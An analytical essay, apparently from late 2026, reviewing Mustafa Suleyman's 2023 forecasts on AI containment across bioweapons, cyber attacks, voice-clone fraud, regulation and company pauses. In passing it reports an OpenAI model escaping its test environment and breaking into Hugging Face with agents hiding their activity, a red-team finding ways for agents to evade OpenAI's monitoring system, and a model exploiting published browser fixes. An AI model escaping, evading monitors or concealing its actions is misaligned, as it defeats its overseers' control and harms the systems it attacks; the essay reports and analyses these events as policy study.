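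Leading AI companies have acted on the danger before anyone has proved it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and with filters aimed at biological and similar weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make them. Two months later OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent. Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak to a pathogen designed with AI. The evidence so far is about how much models can help, and in the laboratory they have helped little or not at all.

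### Cyber attacks

Computer security offers much more evidence, including real attacks. AISI runs some of its tests on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Before stalling, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows the model's skill rather than how likely it is to succeed against a well-guarded company.

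In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested the successor model, GLM-5.3, on a real product, the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before every user receives them, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is the closest thing so far to the harmful download that Bartlett described. However, it was a controlled experiment, and a criminal would still have to lure victims to a website and then use the access.

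Attackers have used AI outside the laboratory too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which the spies used the company's own model, Claude, for almost all the work. It also lists attacks by suspected Chinese groups on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Booz Allen uses dramatic language, as might be expected from a company that sells cyber defence, but the intrusions were real. Anthropic and OpenAI had not released the weights of the models involved, so these two intrusions did not depend on the proliferation that Suleyman feared.

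Ordinary criminals seem to have changed less. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw good evidence in September that attackers use AI to polish fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He saw little sign that they commonly use it to find unknown flaws, probably because they still make enough money from old, unfixed ones.

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, according to the French technology site Clubic. If that share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The number of flaws is a poor measure of damage, since one flaw in a widely used product can matter more than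 a thousand obscure ones.

Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and little had happened. A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits, "I'm nervous about it." GLM-5.3 was also slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, so it did not fully test his claim. Mantell and Stewart give it a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

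Suleyman also expected AI to help with defence. He pointed out that it already filters spam and flags suspicious card payments, and he thought that people working with AI would keep adapting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can.

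Papadatos has the stronger argument for now. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders also have to repair them on every machine, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can guide an attacker. Still, some of the surge in recorded flaws is defensive work, since developers can fix only the flaws they know about. This work will make software safer if they install the fixes before open models catch up with closed ones, and by AISI's estimate they have four to seven months to do so.

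### Fraud and cloned voices

Bartlett told Suleyman about a grandmother who nearly sent money to a caller imitating her son's voice. Suleyman answered that people had learned to recognise email scams and would learn to recognise these too, and that banks would move from two forms of identification to three or four.

Reported losses, by contrast, rose by about two thirds in two years. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $12.5 billion in losses in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Investment scams account for a large part of this, and most of the losses did not involve voice cloning. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about $893 million of the 2025 total, or roughly 4%. The true share is probably higher, since victims of a good imitation may never find out that it was one. Still, of the harms in this section, AI-assisted fraud has the clearest evidence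 of damage to large numbers of people.

Banks have been slower than Suleyman expected. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity. Extra identification would not have protected the grandmother, because it confirms the customer's identity to the bank, and she was the real customer. She needed a way to check the caller, such as ringing her son back on his usual number. That kind of scepticism helps, but each person has to remember it while frightened.

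### What would fulfil the five-year forecast

The forecast about harmful downloads at home, which has a deadline of September 2028, is a claim about what is possible, so it could come true without any attack. It requires a model that people can download and run at home, and that makes serious harm much easier. People have been able to download models since before the interview. If the models that home computers can run stay a year behind the best ones, home computers will run the equivalent of today's best models by the end of 2027, nine months before the deadline.

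The third is harder to settle because neither man defined "incredibly harmful". If working attacks on a popular browser are enough, GLM-5.3 is already harmful enough, and the forecast will come true once a model that capable fits on a home machine. If the words mean mass casualties, the laboratory trial gives little support so far. A controlled study would settle the question if untrained people using a model on ordinary home hardware did clearly better at a seriously dangerous task than people with only the internet. A documented attack of the same kind would also settle it. On present trends, the forecast will probably come true for cyber attacks before the deadline, but it is still open for biology.

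## Has anything been contained?

### The argument and Bartlett's objection

Suleyman wanted governments to act before dangerous models became public. His argument in *AI is becoming more dangerous* begins with the fact that AI is omni-use. The same core technology can find a tumour on a chest X-ray or a target for an air strike, so banning it would also lose the good uses. Because those uses are very valuable, companies will keep making AI cheaper and selling it to more people. Rival companies and countries will speed up because each expects the others to. Some possible harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are too severe to learn from by trial and error. He concluded that states must restrict access to the most capable systems and follow the precautionary principle, the rule that a risky activity should wait until there is good reason to think it safe.

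Bartlett kept returning to the problem that the demand that makes containment urgent also makes it hard to achieve. He argued that a prime minister facing an election would not slow down an industry that might be worth $15 trillion, that founders want status and money, and that a country that holds back falls behind. He thought every incentive worked against containment, at least until a tragedy. Suleyman largely agreed. He said extreme compromise had only ever followed a catastrophe such as the Second World War or come from the threat of mutual destruction, but he wanted governments to act without waiting for either.

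The strength of the objection depends on what a laboratory would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. If it would stop too, mistrust is driving the race, and inspections could end it. If it would carry on because winning is worth so much, inspections would only expose the cheating, and someone would have to punish it. Suleyman seems to have thought mistrust was the main problem, since he called the race a "self fulfilling prophecy" and saw room for "massive cooperation" with China, but Bartlett's prime minister would race whatever other countries did.

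Suleyman's expectations shifted during the conversation. At 18:38 Bartlett asked whether people would work out how to stop the bad uses, and he answered, "I do think we will," because nation states could still regulate. At 1:24:24, after complaining that even covid-19 had not ended risky research on viruses, he said the odds were low. He had just admitted to feeling "angry and sad and pessimistic", which may explain part of the change. Bartlett then said he couldn't see how anyone so well informed could believe in containment. At 1:27:04 Suleyman replied that he had never said containment was possible, only that "it must be", although his first answer had implied that it was.

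Suleyman's "must" reflects how much depends on containment, but it gives no reason to expect containment to succeed. His only argument that containment is possible was that people who deny it are accepting AI as the inevitable next stage of human evolution. That makes their view unwelcome but doesn't show that it is false. The stakes can still be a good reason to try. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as an attempt to prevent it, an attempt with a 1% chance of working has an expected benefit of ten times its cost.

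### What earlier technologies suggest

The precedents Suleyman cited are better evidence of whether AI can be contained than his claim that it "must" be. He admitted that past bans had worked largely where cheaper or equally effective alternatives existed. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, the gases in fridges and aerosols that damaged the ozone layer, and companies could replace them, but AI has no such substitute.

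Blinding lasers are more like AI than Suleyman suggested, because lasers are omni-use too. Surgeons, builders and shops use them every day, and the 1995 treaty protocol banned only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. States can therefore outlaw one use of a widespread technology. But the protocol binds governments, which control their armies, and Suleyman was at least as worried about individuals.

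Suleyman's main example of containment was the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Suleyman said three countries had given theirs up. The count is four if it includes South Africa as well as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up Soviet weapons on their territory. Bartlett objected that uranium is expensive and hard to handle, and that he couldn't keep it in a shed. Suleyman agreed and added that nobody can download uranium-235.

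The concession is less damaging to his case for limiting who trains new frontier models. Training one takes a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and Inflection had spent about $1.3 billion on its computer. Governments can track such chips, though less easily than enriched uranium. The finished weights, however, are a file, and inspectors cannot count its copies. The limit on training also weakens with time. Suleyman replied "That's the problem" when Bartlett joked that the computer would cost as much as an iPhone in a couple of years.

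He also told Bartlett that nobody had ever applied the precautionary principle to a new technology, but biologists did so in 1974, when leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Work resumed under safety rules that grew out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The biologists stopped before any accident had happened, which makes this a more encouraging precedent than his own. However, they were a small community and were not competing for trillions of dollars.

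### The ten steps and what became of them

Suleyman's book ends with ten steps towards containment:

1. Safety: companies and governments pay for far more technical safety research.
2. Audits: outsiders inspect powerful systems.
3. Choke points: states use bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as advanced chips, to buy time.
4. Makers: critics of the technology help to build it.
5. Businesses: companies take on duties beyond profit.
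6. Governments: states acquire technical expertise, regulate AI and tax it.
7. Alliances: countries agree treaties and create shared institutions.
8. Culture: developers admit failures and learn from them openly.
9. Movements: the public demands change.
10. Coherence: all these efforts reinforce one another.

He and Bartlett discussed several measures that are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

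| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audits of powerful models | Adopted in part, mostly by voluntary agreement |
| Limits on chip exports | Adopted, then weakened |
| Taxes to slow AI companies | Never tried |
| Regulation in the EU | Adopted, then partly delayed |
| Federal regulation in the US | Adopted in a limited form, then reversed |
| Regulation in China | Adopted in part, with more promised |
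| A global body able to slow technology down | Never tried |
| An end to gain-of-function research | Adopted in part in the US |
| No pursuit of autonomous or self-improving AI | Never tried |

**Audits.** In July 2023 Microsoft promised that independent experts would test any highly capable new model it trained before the model was released (Microsoft, 2023). Some companies have since given outsiders deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. These inspections can find real faults, but they depend on the company's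 consent. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had floated the idea for years and still had to find a neutral evaluator, define the work and agree on a start date.

**Chips and taxes.** The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits six weeks after the interview. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. A control that the government will relax for a share of the sales is hard to use as a choke point. No major economy appears to have taxed AI companies to slow them down. Bartlett predicted that companies would move to Dubai to avoid such a tax. Suleyman thought most of the talent would stay in a few big cities for about ten years, but agreed that countries would eventually have to act together.

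The EU has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) records that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google all backed the voluntary code that helps companies comply. In July 2025, legislators said the Act's timeline would not change, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft signs up for European Union’s AI code of conduct* (2025). A year later, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, most of which had been due in August 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

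In the US, President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the size of Inflection's largest. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He has since accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but he told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

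Suleyman had expected nation states to restrain AI companies, but the Pentagon has even penalised one that sought limits on the use of its own technology. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

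China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This gives some support to Suleyman's claim that China and the West share an interest, but it would be much harder for either side to let the other inspect its laboratories than to share this fear.

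**A global body.** Suleyman imagined a body combining the UN Security Council and the World Trade Organization that could "introduce friction when necessary". In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both can inform and advise, but neither has the power to slow anyone down. Suleyman allowed 20 years for this, and that time has not yet passed.

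**Gain-of-function research** makes pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study them. Suleyman wanted it shut down worldwide. The US paused funding for some of it between 2014 and 2017, and in May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until a new policy was ready. The order fell short of what Suleyman wanted because it did not close laboratories that rely on other funders. It still shows that a government can restrict a line of research when little money depends on it.

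**Autonomy and self-improvement.** Suleyman told Bartlett that autonomy was a capability "we should not be pursuing". He made an exception for self-driving cars, because engineers can monitor them closely and check their behaviour repeatedly. He was mainly concerned about weapons that choose to kill and AI designed to improve itself online without human oversight. Developers have nevertheless made AI agents central to their work. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and at times tried to hide their activity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Suleyman called it "a warning shot". In a declaration, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, demands that nobody design AI that can improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, but no major government has adopted such a ban.

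### The companies' pauses

The clearest examples of precaution have come from AI companies. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a clearer case of precaution than OpenAI's pause.

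These decisions count against Bartlett's view that only a tragedy would make anyone hold back, though they were small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A longer pause would achieve little unless rivals joined it, and Herrera notes that AI executives think they would need the government's consent to pause together without breaking antitrust law. Trump dismissed the fears behind these proposals as exaggerated.

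### Suleyman's own conduct

Bartlett asked why Suleyman had started an AI company if he was so worried. He answered that experimenting was the best way to show how to build contained AI, and that critics who stood back gave up their chance to shape it. He added that Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had a legal duty to balance profit against the company's effects on the world. He called this a small step. It was probably smaller than he suggested, because in Delaware, where many such companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

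Inflection's public-benefit status also did not stop Microsoft from hiring Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the company's staff in March 2024. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection continued as a smaller business, and Suleyman joined a company without that status. He has defended Microsoft as "very careful", telling Bloomberg (2025) that its customers trust it for that reason.

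In November 2025, Suleyman launched a Microsoft team to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he promised systems that would serve people, specialise in fields such as medicine and have limited autonomy. His example was a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. He argued that specialised systems are easier to contain, which is plausible, but Microsoft also builds general reasoning models.

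By then he was using "containment" more narrowly. In 2023 the term included keeping dangerous tools away from people who might misuse them. In the essay he defined it as "secure and control", and he wrote mainly about whether a superintelligence would stay under human command. He admitted that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee such a system would be safe, which by his 2023 standard was a reason to wait.

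Yet in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), published the same day, he said of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps make better AI, "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". His warning to Bartlett was about self-improvement without human oversight, so he could argue that Microsoft's version is different, but he had also said that containment sometimes means saying no.

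In the same interview, he said "We are accelerationists", though he wanted technology to go "as fast as possible" only within constraints. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he called acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". Even with those qualifications, his position had changed. In 2023 he wanted developers to go slowly until they had good reason to think AI was controllable, which put the burden of proof on them. Going as fast as the constraints allow shifts that burden to whoever wants a constraint.

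On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document that will guide model development from 2027. The code forbids models to resist correction or shutdown and, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, to hide their reasoning. Suleyman said Microsoft would use it in training after six weeks of public comment. Training can make a model more likely to follow a rule but cannot guarantee compliance. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) describes the code as applying to Microsoft's own MAI models, so it would not cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft also sells.

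That day Suleyman told Herrera it was time for laboratories to coordinate, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Disclosure would help outsiders judge the danger, but it is a much weaker measure than the global body he had proposed to Bartlett. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact.

On 7 December 2026 Suleyman said that Microsoft was two or perhaps three months behind the frontier "deliberately", because the cost of being at the front was very high. Lichtenberg reports this as part of Suleyman's case for putting safety first, though the cost could also be financial. A simpler explanation for the gap is that, until late 2025, an agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from its own research into human-level AI and capped the size of its models (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman told Axios then that his team would need "a good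 year or two" to produce frontier models, and only 13 months have passed. When he launched seven models earlier in 2026, TechRadar quoted the company as aiming to keep developers "at the absolute frontier". Raschka measured a lag of about three months for the best Chinese open-weight model, so a lag of that length would offer little protection even if Microsoft chose it.

A sympathetic reading is that Suleyman has done what he told Bartlett he would do. He said in 2023 that building AI in order to make it safer was "full of contradictions", and he has since taken that argument to Microsoft, which has far more influence than Inflection. He still calls safety, alignment and containment "the only thing that matters". A less sympathetic reading is that his advice has softened wherever it would have held Microsoft back, and that he now accepts AI self-improvement under oversight and recommends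 disclosure instead of a body that could slow companies down.

The evidence favours the second reading, though it does not show that he is insincere. In 2023 he asked developers to give up some of AI's benefits until they could be more confident of controlling it. He has claimed only one such sacrifice for Microsoft, its lag behind the frontier, and the company would probably have been behind anyway.
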